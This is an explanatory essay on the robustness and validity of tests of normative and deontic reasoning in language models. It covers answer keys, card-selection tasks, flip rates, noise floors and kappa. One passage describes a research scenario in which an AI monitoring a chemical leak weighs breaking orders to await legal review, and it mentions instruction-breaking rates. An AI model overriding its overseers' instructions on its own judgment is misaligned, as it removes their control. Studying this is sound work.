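# How robust and valid are tests of normative reasoning in language models?

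## What the tests measure and what robustness and validity mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting which words come next. People ask them whether a friend behaved badly or what a rule requires, and researchers have built tests to find out how well the models answer. The tests concern normative reasoning, a wide class. Part of it is deontic reasoning: inference about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, which logicians have treated as a formal system since the 1950s. The rest consists of judgments of right, wrong and blame, where no formal system settles the matter. (Usage varies. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the wider term for the deontic part alone.)

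A high score on such a test may mean that a model can reason about duties, that the questions were in its training data, or that it favours whichever answer the test happens to reward. Most of the technical terms exist to distinguish these cases.

### One rule, three ways of scoring

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." Once blood is spilled, wearing gloves is obligatory. Working without them is therefore forbidden, since an act is forbidden exactly when not doing it is obligatory. Wearing them is also permitted, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. Permission is weaker than obligation. If no blood has been spilled, a nurse who is permitted to wear gloves may also leave them off, as far as this rule goes. Logicians write OA for "A is obligatory" and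 PA for "A is permitted", so OA implies PA, "not PA" is equivalent to "O not-A", and "not OA" is equivalent to "P not-A".

Even when there is no blood, the nurse may still need to wear gloves, because another rule may require them. Inferring from the absence of blood that the nurse need not wear them is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent, and Ozeki and colleagues include this inference among their test items.

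With a rule like this, a tester can write the answer key in advance. Abe and colleagues present four cards, here standing for blood, no blood, gloves and no gloves, and the model must pick the ones a checker has to turn over. The right cards are "blood" and "no gloves", since nothing behind the other two could reveal a violation. A model scores a point for picking exactly those two and zero if it adds a third. This kind of scoring, called exact matching, is common in the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and found that 81.3% used it at least in part.

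An answer key is only as good as the theory behind it, and standard deontic logic conflicts with ordinary judgment in some well-known cases. It allows the inference from "You must post the letter" to "You must post the letter or ...", which most people would reject. Philosophers call this Ross's paradox. It also treats some ordinary inferences as invalid. Told "You may eat an apple or a banana", ordinary listeners conclude that they may eat an apple, but this doesn't follow in the standard system. A key that strictly followed the logic would therefore mark a model wrong for interpreting such sentences as people ordinarily do.

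If the glove box is empty, the patient is bleeding heavily, and the nurse goes ahead with bare hands, the rule does not decide whether she did wrong, so testers ask people and count how often the model's verdict matches theirs. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) describe comparison with human judgment as the gold standard where no ground truth exists, but they note that it is slow and expensive and that survey participants increasingly submit answers written by AI. One study they cite put the share at up to 45% of submissions. Some testers replace the human raters with another language model, which Kilov and colleagues compare to having "the students mark each other's homework".

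Tests that compare models with human verdicts also have a deeper limit, which more money for surveys would not remove. Matching those verdicts is evidence about prediction, but whether it is also evidence about moral reasoning depends on how much one trusts the humans and on why the model matched them. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives the analogy of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions, including their mistakes. That ability alone would not make the system competent at mathematics.

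The remaining method scores a model by whether its answers agree with each other, so it needs no right answer. For example, a model can be asked whether it approves of what the nurse did and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes it. Huang (2026) observes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a yes to one question should go with a no to the other. Ozeki and colleagues apply the same idea to logic. A model that accepts the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" ought to accept the contrapositive, the step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Scoring by self-agreement is attractive wherever decent people disagree about the verdict. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, call coherence a floor and not a target, meaning that a model must first be able to hold a moral outlook steadily, whichever outlook one wants it to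 have. The method can expose an incoherent model without any moral premise, but it cannot catch a model that is coherently wrong.

### Flips, and the flips that happen anyway

Most tests of robustness also rely on self-agreement. The tester makes a perturbation, a controlled change to a test item that should not affect the right answer, such as giving the nurse a different name or replacing "must" with "is required to". If the verdict changes, it has flipped, and the flip rate is the share of items whose verdicts flip.

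A high flip rate can partly reflect randomness, because models also flip when the question hasn't changed. They usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question can therefore get "forbidden" on one run and "permitted" on the next. The noise floor is how often a model's answers differ when the tester repeats the identical item.

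Suppose a tester gives a model the same 100 cases twice, and 8 verdicts differ. She then edits the cases, say by changing the weather in each story, and compares the new verdicts with the first set. If 7 or 8 differ, she has no evidence that the edit had any effect, because about 8 would have differed without it. Even 12 would be weak evidence. With 100 cases and a true rate of 8%, the count has a standard deviation of nearly 3, and the count from the unedited rerun varies just as much. The edited cases would have to produce roughly 7 or 8 more differences than the rerun before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 cases, a gap of about two and a half percentage points would be enough. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

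In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Surface edits, such as deleting a sentence or inserting an irrelevant one, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The noise floor, meaning the rate at which verdicts flip without any edit, averaged 8.3%, and they conclude that the edits had little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency.

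That reading is a bit generous. The average hides the steadiest model, GPT-4.1, whose flip rate of 7.3% was above its floor of 3.9%. The two numbers also measure slightly different things. A case counted toward the floor if any of three identical runs gave a different verdict, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a flip when a single new verdict differed from the most common of those three. The floor therefore had more chances to register a difference. If a model wavers between two verdicts, chance alone should produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the floor (this arithmetic is not theirs), or about 3% to 5.5% for the average floor. So the surface edits probably had an effect, though a small one. A noise floor is a fair comparison only when the tester computes it for each model and in the same way as the flip rate.

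The edits must also be fair, and Kilov and colleagues set two conditions for this. An edit must preserve everything morally relevant, because otherwise a changed answer may be a correct response to a different case. It must also be capable of changing a model's answer, because an unchanged answer after an edit too weak to matter doesn't show robustness. People can check the first condition by reading the edited cases. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two reviewers read 100 altered posts and judged that all of them kept the core conflict. They passed 94% on every check, and the rest had small faults such as a shift in tone.

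### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement mislead in another way. Imagine two raters who each call 90% of acts permitted and hand out their verdicts without reading the cases. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the cases where both happen to answer "forbidden"). Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, removes the part of the agreement that luck would produce:

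kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. One computes chance agreement by multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding the products. If the two careless raters had agreed on 85% of cases, their kappa would be only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

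Chance agreement can also be calculated from raw agreement and kappa. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva rearranged the instructions around the same stories, the verdicts agreed 67.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55, so chance agreement was (0.676 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 28%. The models chose among five verdicts, so chance agreement would have been 20% if they had used all five equally often. It was higher because they preferred some verdicts to others.

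Researchers can use kappa to compare scales with different numbers of categories. In the same study, two people sorted 100 free-text answers into the five verdicts and agreed on 66.1% of them, a kappa of 0.57. When the researchers merged the verdicts into two, according to whether the storyteller was at fault, agreement rose to 88.7%. Much of that rise came from having fewer verdicts, which raised chance agreement from about 21% to about 53%. Kappa still rose to 0.76, so the two people were more consistent on the coarser question, but the gain was smaller than the rise in raw agreement.

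### Reliable, robust, valid

Reliability means that a test gives the same result when someone repeats it. Robustness means that verdicts stay the same when the test is changed slightly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. It covers whether the items represent the whole ability (content validity), whether scores predict behaviour elsewhere (predictive validity), and whether scores rise and fall with scores on tests of the same thing but not with scores on tests of something else (convergent and discriminant validity). Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any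 evidence about construct validity.

A model that always answers "forbidden" shows the difference between robustness and validity. Its noise floor is zero and no rewording changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust, but its answers don't depend on whether an act is forbidden. If 60% of the acts in a test are forbidden, it scores 60%. Its kappa is 0, because it agrees with the key exactly as often as chance would predict, but a less obvious strategy that also ignores the content might get a kappa above 0. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, which checks whether a model lists the same moral considerations after irrelevant material is added to a story. A model that recited the same generic list for every story would pass perfectly.

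In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 to argue moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels, with the model judging its own arguments. After training, swapping the order of the two options changed the verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4% on a separate test, picking the moral of a fable from five choices. That drop is small, though larger than chance would readily explain, and it concerns one small model. The example is persuasive because the consistency was so easy to produce. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, cut order flips to 2.1%, but with those examples the model declared 32 of 587 clear-cut cases irresolvable, up from 5.

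Validity is also threatened by contamination, which is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of reasoning to it. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of a 2026 *Nature* article on testing moral competence, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that models have already learned the published moral test questions and the commentary on them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used only posts from early 2025 to reduce overlap with training data. Other researchers write new items or look for signs that models have memorised existing ones.

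### When a verdict ought to change

No perturbation can show that the always-"forbidden" model fails to change its verdict when it should. If a dry floor replaces the spilled blood, the nurse no longer has an obligation under the rule, but the model still answers "forbidden". May's example is lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent judge takes the party into account and ignores irrelevant details such as the day of the week. Sensitivity is therefore not a fault in itself, and a good test includes both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that should not.

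Libert and colleagues measure this with simulated cases. In one, an AI system monitoring a chemical leak is under orders to wait for legal review before intervening. They raise the harm in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They do not specify the step at which the system should act, but they require its verdicts to move in one direction as the harm grows, switching at most once. In other versions of the case, a manager gives permission to intervene. This removes the conflict, so a model that still holds back fails.

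Many edits are harder to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added lines such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" to some stories. A reader might reasonably blame the storyteller more after that admission, so they do not count every resulting flip as an error. The model may be responding to evidence or to rhetoric. They treat retelling a story in the third person as leaving the conflict intact, but grant that it can subtly shift who seems responsible. A flip rate is therefore weaker evidence of error when the edit may have changed something relevant.

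Test results also depend on the model's settings. A reasoning model is trained to write out extended working before it answers, and some researchers have hoped that this would make its verdicts more consistent. Many systems offer a thinking mode that turns this working on or off, so testers can study its effect without changing the model. Huang tested ten models in 23 such configurations and reported each separately. Libert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature could shift the rate at which a model broke its instructions by up to 48 percentage points.

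## Tests with an answer key: inference patterns and card selection

Two benchmarks of normative reasoning from Keio University in Tokyo have answer keys. Ozeki and colleagues ask whether one sentence about duties follows from another, and Abe and colleagues use card problems like the one about the nurse and her gloves. On both, the models lost some marks because of the questions, not their reasoning.

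### Eleven patterns and eight syllogisms

Ozeki and colleagues built 640 short problems from 11 deontic patterns, such as "not required, therefore permitted not to". The model sees a premise and a conclusion and answers "entailment" or "non-entailment". Each pattern appears with three kinds of content: believable, contrary to common sense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and made up ("It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). Another 480 problems are syllogisms, arguments with two premises. For example, all first-years must hand in assignments, Mia doesn't have to, so Mia is not a first-year. The syllogisms follow eight patterns, made from four argument forms that each have an "all" version and an "if" version. A parallel set of epistemic problems replaces duty with certainty ("It is certain that", "It might be").

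Five models from 2024 answered each problem once at temperature 0: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), and Microsoft's Phi-4. With no worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the deontic patterns ranged from 70.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.2% for GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o also scored highest on the syllogisms, with 78.3%.

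The syllogism scores of the two Llama models cannot both be right. The main results table gives them identical rows, to the second decimal: 56.25% without examples, 46.67% with examples and 58.33% with written reasoning. The same paper's breakdown by content averages 56.25% for the 8B model and 71.0% for the 70B model, so the row belongs to the smaller one. The slip matters because Ozeki and colleagues also conclude that worked examples made the Llama models worse at syllogisms. That is true of the 8B model, but in the appendix the 70B model does as well or better with examples on every pattern. (The appendix has a copying fault too. Its figures for denying the antecedent repeat those for another fallacy in every cell, so it can't show how often models made that particular mistake.)

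### "Must", therefore "may"

GPT-4o inferred "You may" from "You must", which looks like the easiest step in the set, in 34 of 60 problems, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 23. Yet GPT-4o accepted the contrapositive, from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", in all 60. Ozeki and colleagues treat this gap as a failure of consistency. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday et al., 2024) had already found that even the best models of the time gave logically inconsistent judgments across patterns involving certainty and possibility.

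Part of the gap comes from the wording. The problems express permission in five ways: permissible, acceptable, permitted, allowed, and "can choose to". When asked whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", GPT-4o answered no, writing that the premise makes it necessary while the conclusion makes it optional. That reading is fair, because "can choose to" suggests permission not to do something as well as permission to do it. The phrase causes less trouble in the negative, because "You cannot choose to lie" ordinarily just forbids lying. The English sentences are therefore not quite contrapositives, although the formulas are.

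It is harder to say how many failures the phrase "can choose to" explains. GPT-4o failed 26 of the 60 problems, but only 12 problems use the phrase if the five wordings occur equally often (the paper gives no count). When the prompt included a solved example of each pattern, GPT-4o failed 11, three or four in every batch of 20. That is about what we would expect if the phrase were the only remaining obstacle, but it would not explain the other failures that occurred without the examples.

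One explanation is that models interpret "may" as people do in ordinary conversation. People who hear "You may take the train" usually infer that they may also not take it, since a speaker who meant "must" would have said so. A model that understands "may" in this way will refuse to derive it from "must". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, labels the inference from "may" to "may also not" as acceptable in everyday reasoning. Combining this label with the 2025 key, which accepts the inference from "must" to "may", leads to a contradiction: you must tell the truth, so you may tell it, so you may also not tell it.

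### Three disputed patterns

Ozeki and colleagues deliberately depart from standard deontic logic in the 2025 answer key for three of the eleven patterns. They accept the inference about the apple and the banana, known as free choice permission. They reject the inference in Ross's paradox and its counterpart for permission, from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance". These patterns supply 160 of the 640 problems, so a program that applied standard deontic logic without error would score 75%, lower than four of the five models.

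The choice is defensible, because a key has to rest on some account of "or" and every account has problems. For example, if a nurse may leave the room, the standard logic implies that she may leave the room or empty the drug cabinet. Adding free choice to that logic then implies that she may empty the drug cabinet. Logicians call this permission explosion, and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) argues that it can arise even without the first step. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which is about writing deontic logic as computer programs, also challenges the intuition behind Ross's paradox. It concludes that there is no paradox, because "post it or burn it" is true only because of the posting, and the original duty gives no basis for introducing the burning.

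The choice of answer key changes which model scores best. The table separates the three disputed patterns from the eight on which the key and standard deontic logic agree. It uses the appendix's pattern-by-pattern results for prompts without examples, which Ozeki and colleagues do not split this way. The last column marks the same answers by standard deontic logic, assuming that every answer was one of the two allowed.

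| Model | Published score | Eight agreed patterns | Three disputed patterns | Score by standard logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 90.6% | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 87.1% | 64.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8% | 91.7% | 40.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 73.5% | 60.6% | 65.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks fourth when scored by the published key and first when scored by standard logic. It also leads on the agreed patterns, but by only 5 problems out of 480.

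The split also weakens Ozeki and colleagues' conclusion that models do worse on duty than on certainty in these single-premise patterns. GPT-4o scores 84.2% for duty and 93.8% for certainty, but the epistemic set contains only the eight agreed patterns. On those eight, GPT-4o scores 90.6% for duty, Llama 3.3 70B scores 91.7% in both domains, and GPT-4o-mini does slightly better on duty. Only Phi-4 still has a wide gap, with 83.1% for duty and 92.1% for certainty.

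The gains from worked examples also came mostly from the disputed patterns. With one solved example per pattern in the prompt, GPT-4o rose to 97.0% and Llama 3.3 70B to 94.1%. One of those examples gives the model the answer to Ross's paradox by stating that a duty to mail a letter does not yield a duty to mail it or burn it. Disputed patterns accounted for 96 of the 98 problems Llama 3.3 70B gained and 56 of the 82 GPT-4o gained. Llama 3.3 70B had learned which convention the testers had adopted and almost nothing else. Ozeki and colleagues themselves suspect that the gains may reflect superficial pattern matching.

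Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised GPT-4o's average only from 84.2% to 85.3%, but its results on some inference patterns changed much more, in both directions. Its agreement with the key rose from 40% to 100% on Ross's paradox, but fell from 71.7% to 31.7% on the step from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to", even though the two are plainly equivalent. On the syllogisms, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 78.3% to 85.9%.

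A tester can make the choice of answer key explicit by publishing two. In the 2026 study, Ozeki and colleagues gave each of 200 problems one label for formal validity and another for everyday acceptability. The labels differ on 120 problems, half of them deontic. On those 120, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, matched the formal label 83.9% of the time and the everyday label 8.9%, so the same answers would score well or badly depending on the key. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, the model matched the formal label 97.2% of the time. When the prompt asked what people would naturally infer, the model matched the everyday label only 48.9% of the time, so telling a model which standard to use does not guarantee that it will. Across the four reasoning models, answers to the original prompt matched the everyday label on 12.5% of Ross problems and 36.3% of free choice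 problems.

Nobody has yet checked the everyday labels against ordinary people's judgments. The labels are based on the literature in logic and linguistics, and annotators with expertise in logic chose the problems. Ozeki and colleagues acknowledge that whether the labels match human judgments on individual items is still an open question.

*ModalBench* computes its answer key instead of relying on intuition. For each of 1,500 problems, a program derives the answer from the formal semantics of one of five logics, including the deontic logic D. The key is exact, but only relative to the logic used. For example, the inference from "must" to "may" is valid in D but not in K, the weakest of the five. Three models scored between 73% and 91% when they reasoned step by step. They did worst on K, where they applied a principle that is valid only in some stronger systems.

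### Believable, unbelievable and nonsense content

People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, whatever the argument's logical form, which psychologists call a content effect. In 2025, Ozeki and colleagues found this effect in the language models they tested. GPT-4o correctly answered 94.0% of the deontic problems with believable content, 87.3% of those with nonsense content and 72.3% of those that contradict common sense. Phi-4 also fits the pattern. The paper's table gives it 88.0% on unbelievable content and 75.9% on believable content, but averaging the appendix figures shows that these two numbers are swapped.

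The comparison also needs correcting for Ross's paradox, a pattern on which most models do badly. The researchers wrote no believable problems for it, so it lowers the scores for only the other two kinds of content. Without it, the gap between believable and unbelievable content is 17 points for GPT-4o, 11 for Phi-4, and between 3.5 and 5 for the other three models. Each kind of content then has 200 problems, so chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points. The effect of belief is therefore clear in two of the five models.

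The effect of believability can be large where it appears. GPT-4o derived "must not" from "not permitted" in all 20 believable problems but in only 9 of the 20 unbelievable ones. Because the model had to reply with a single word, we can't tell whether it made a logical error or rejected a sentence because it sounded wrong.

Content had less regular effects on the syllogisms. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.9% on unbelievable content, 60.6% on believable content and 41.3% on nonsense. With made-up words, all five models scored between 20% and 30% on the form used for Mia when the rule began with "all", and 100% when it began with "if". The wording of the 20 "all" problems is a more likely cause of the low scores than lack of ability, because the models' scores differ much more elsewhere. The answer key can't simply be wrong, though, because GPT-4o got 80% of those problems right after seeing solved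 examples.

At least one syllogism has the wrong answer in the key. Its premises are that wedding guests customarily bring a gift and that you are not required to bring one, and its conclusion is that you are not invited. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 answered that the conclusion does not follow, and Ozeki and colleagues count both answers as errors. Both models were right, because a custom is not a requirement.

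### Turning over cards

In the card selection task, the tester asks which situations could break a rule, and disputes about the meaning of "or" don't come up. The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the task in 1966, so some models may have memorized it. Abe and colleagues wrote 20 deontic rules, such as "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room", and 20 descriptive rules about numbers, letters and symbols. They also wrote versions with "not" added to the condition, the consequence, or both, which gave 80 problems of each type. They gave nine open models each rule with four numbered cards and told them to name the cards to turn over, without turning over more than necessary.

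Every correct answer consists of two cards. A model that picked two of the four cards at random would be right one time in six, and one that randomly picked one condition card and one consequence card would be right one time in four. A model can score near these levels without guessing, because exact matching gives no credit for getting only one card right. Google's small Gemma 3 4B scored 17.5% on the deontic rules without examples, close to one in six, yet it turned over the right condition card in 97.5% of the problems. It usually failed to pick the consequence card that could show a violation.

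Abe and colleagues left rules that grant permission out of the test to keep the answers uniform. If a rule allows a visitor to enter when the lamp is on, for example, nothing the visitor does can break it, so the right answer is to turn over no cards. The omission is understandable, but such problems would have exposed a model that always turns over two cards without checking whether the rule imposes a duty.

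All nine models did better on deontic than on descriptive rules with every prompt, in 23 comparisons altogether. People also do better when the rule concerns a norm, and fewer than 10% of them solve the abstract version. According to the text of the paper, the models' advantage ranges from 5.0 to 41.2 percentage points, but the results table gives 45 points for Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, when prompted without examples. The card selection rates in the appendix are compatible with either figure. Since 41.2 is the next highest value in the table, the range in the text probably omits that cell by mistake. The discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the result.

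It is less clear that duty causes the advantage. The deontic rules describe situations that make sense, with guards, lawyers and doors, while the descriptive rules pair things arbitrarily, such as prime numbers and lowercase letters. The design has no descriptive rules with everyday content, such as "If it is sunny, the guard unlocks the door", so it does not separate the effect of duty from the effect of sensible content.

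Some descriptive problems are also ambiguous. In one, the rule is that if a card does not show a musical note, its opposite side does not contain a word for a feeling. The cards show a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the correct choices in the answer key are the percent sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also turned over "Fast", which Abe and colleagues find hard to interpret. But the "Fast" card doesn't show a musical note either, so if the rule is read literally, its other side should not have a feeling word, and checking this requires turning it over. The key assumes that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other, which the printed prompt never states.

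This is probably not an isolated case. On descriptive rules with "not" in both halves, gpt-oss-120b turned over the corresponding unneeded card 45% of the time and Qwen3-32B 55% of the time. On rules with "not" only in the consequence, where the ambiguity does not arise, the rates were 5% and 10%. Deontic cards mostly avoid the problem because they describe whole situations, and this may explain some of the strongest models' advantage on deontic rules. Some deontic cards have other flaws. For a rule that obliges a guard to unlock a door, the card for a violation reads "Guard leaving", but a guard could unlock the door and then leave. Six of the nine models failed that problem.

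### Right answers from matching words

In the card task, people often turn over the cards that the rule mentions and overlook the word "not", a habit psychologists call matching bias. Abe and colleagues included the four versions of each rule to find out whether models show the same bias. The table applies this bias to the rule about the lamp.

| Rule | Correct cards | Cards the rule mentions | Score for word matching |
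|---|---|---|---|
| If the lamp is on, the visitor must enter | lamp on, visitor outside | lamp on, visitor enters | wrong |
| If the lamp is on, the visitor must not enter | lamp on, visitor enters | lamp on, visitor enters | right |
| If the lamp is not on, the visitor must enter | lamp off, visitor outside | lamp on, visitor enters | wrong |
| If the lamp is not on, the visitor must not enter | lamp off, visitor enters | lamp on, visitor enters | wrong |

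A model that only matched words would solve every simple prohibition and score 25% overall, without working out what would break a rule. Confirmation bias, an older explanation of human errors, holds that people look for cases that fit the rule. A model with this bias would turn over "lamp on" and "visitor outside" for the simple prohibition, and would get all four versions wrong.

Llama 3.3 70B solved all 20 simple prohibitions. On the 20 simple obligations, which differ only by a "not", it turned over the card that could reveal a violation in 30% of cases, so it solved at most 6. In 85% of them it turned over the card showing that somebody had complied. Its score on prohibitions alone would suggest a firm grasp of "must not". The smaller gpt-oss-20b also favored cards that matched the words in the rule. It picked the card that could reveal a violation in 95% and 90% of the problems where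 the rule mentions the offending act, and in 55% and 40% where it doesn't. Confirmation bias cannot account for these figures, and Abe and colleagues conclude that matching bias explains the errors better.

Word matching cannot explain the best results, because gpt-oss-120b solved all 80 deontic problems without examples, including the 60 on which a word matcher fails. The four versions distinguish such a model from a word matcher, which a test of only prohibitions could not do.

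A preference for certain card positions could also explain the results. In all five problems that Abe and colleagues print, the first and third cards are the ones the rule mentions. If the remaining problems follow the same order, a model that prefers those positions would give the same answers as one that picks the cards the rule mentions, and only shuffling the cards would separate the two.

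## Rewording the question: paraphrase, obligation words and point of view

Adding "not" to a rule changes which cards a checker must turn over, so a good model should change its answer. Rewording tests, by contrast, count a changed verdict against the model, so their validity depends on how well the rewording preserves the case. The early study *SaGE* (2024) turned 10,000 moral scenarios into 50,000 questions using paraphrases from a small open model, whose output the researchers looked over and judged suitable. Later studies check more carefully, but their results range from no measurable effect to a case where changing a word or two moved GPT-4o from almost always answering no to almost always answering yes.

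### Eleven versions of each quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each of 2,939 Reddit posts in 11 ways. Three were surface edits, two retold the whole story, and six added a line that might sway a reader, such as an admission of guilt. Four other models then judged every version, making 129,156 judgments. They could blame the storyteller, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers compared each verdict with the same model's usual verdict on the original post, and found that the added lines flipped 10.8% of verdicts.

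| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after retelling | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| Average | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The three surface edits had similarly small effects. Inserting an irrelevant sentence flipped 8.1% of verdicts, deleting a sentence 7.9%, and changing a trivial detail 6.9%. The flips were concentrated in certain posts. Each post's verdict had 12 chances to flip (three edits, four models), and 59.0% of posts had no flips, compared with about 39% expected if flips were random.

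Some of these flips may be correct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give an example of each edit, choosing cases in which at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Their example of a deleted sentence comes from a post about body image, and the sentence gave the storyteller's age, height and weight. A reader could reasonably think those facts mattered to the verdict.

### Is a retold story the same story?

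In every model, retelling flipped verdicts at a rate at least twice the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative even when the conflict stays the same.

That conclusion needs some care, because most of the effect appeared without any change of narrator. The original posts are already in the first person, and the "first-person" retelling keeps the storyteller's voice. It removes references to Reddit and ends with a question such as "Am I at fault?" in place of "Am I the asshole?" This version flipped 21.3% of verdicts, while the third-person version, which calls the storyteller "the main person", flipped 27.3%.

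The instructions and answer labels changed too. The prompt for an original post names the forum and uses its labels, such as "Not the Asshole". The prompt for a retold post calls for a judgment on an ethical dilemma and uses labels such as "Not_At_Fault". These labels differ in meaning, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but is hardly an asshole. The verdicts moved partly as that difference would predict, with 1,852 flips blaming a storyteller the model had cleared and 1,254 going the other way. In the same study, rearranging the instructions around an unchanged story flipped about 23% of verdicts, so the new instructions and labels could account for much of the 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not run an experiment that kept the instructions and labels fixed, which would have isolated the effect of the narrator's voice.

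*ABHBench* (2026) comes closer. It casts the model as an android and records how often it decides to shoot. It also rewrites the prompts in the third person, leaving the scenario, dialogue, choice labels and images unchanged, and finds that perspective changes the models' decisions. However, some of the rewritten prompts ask for an observer's preference instead of the android's own choice, which changes the question slightly. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick rated dilemmas on a scale where a higher score means less blame for the narrator. Both averaged 2.7 when judging as a third party. They averaged 3.3 and 3.8, respectively, when told to imagine being the narrator, and 1.8 and 2.3 when told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. The effect is large, but telling a model to be one of the parties encourages it to take sides.

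It is also unclear whether any retelling can keep the case the same. A first-person account is testimony from someone with a stake in the verdict, so a sensible judge discounts it somewhat, while a neutral third-person account reads like a statement of established facts. A retelling can also lose facts, as an example from van Nuenen and Sachdeva shows. In the original, the storyteller got an old gaming chair from an ex, who said after the breakup to keep it. The retold version, at least as printed, has "their partner" give the chair and say to keep it, but omits the breakup, even though the whole dispute may be about whether a gift still stands after one.

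The audit of 100 edited posts gives only limited reassurance here. The reviewers judged that every post kept its core conflict, and if they were right, the share of edits that destroy it is probably below 3%. But only two of the 11 kinds of edit are retellings. If the sample covered the kinds evenly, about 18 of the posts were retellings, and finding no failures among 18 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. The reviewers also checked for unintended changes. One reported them in 19 posts and the other in 8. Their answers matched on 75 posts, so both objected to only one post, and at least one of them objected to 26. The 94% pass rate comes from their overall verdicts, which were more lenient. The audit also covered only the stories, not the changed labels, and it did not target posts whose verdicts had flipped, where a spoiled edit would do the most damage.

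Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that models explained their verdicts more confidently after a third-person retelling, which they warn could make the advice seem more authoritative. The difference was only about one more confident word, or one fewer hedge, per 1,200 words.

### Which verdicts flip

A flip from "the storyteller" to "both" matters less than a flip to "the other party", since "both" still puts the storyteller at fault. Across all 11 edits, 58.0% of flips changed whether the storyteller was at fault. The share ranged from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 78% for Qwen2.5, which rarely uses the middle verdicts. For the retellings the share was 55%, so about 13% of all verdicts on retold posts changed whether the storyteller was at fault, which is what a person seeking advice would care about most.

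Verdicts that blame only the other party flipped least often, 8.9% of the time. Verdicts that blame only the storyteller flipped 29.8% of the time, "both" 50.6%, and "neither" 54.0%. This ranking is plausible and safer to use than the percentages, which are implausible given the overall flip rate of 12.4% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva report. The original verdicts blamed only the other party 55.6% of the time, so if nearly all the rest flipped at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%. They also give a second figure for "neither", 30.2%.

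They also tested whether a model's inconsistency on the original post predicts flips after an edit. For 200 posts they collected 15 answers from each model and measured the spread with normalized entropy:

NE = −(1 / ln 5) × Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers that gave each of the five verdicts. The measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. A 10 to 5 split between two verdicts gives about 0.4. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 0.157.

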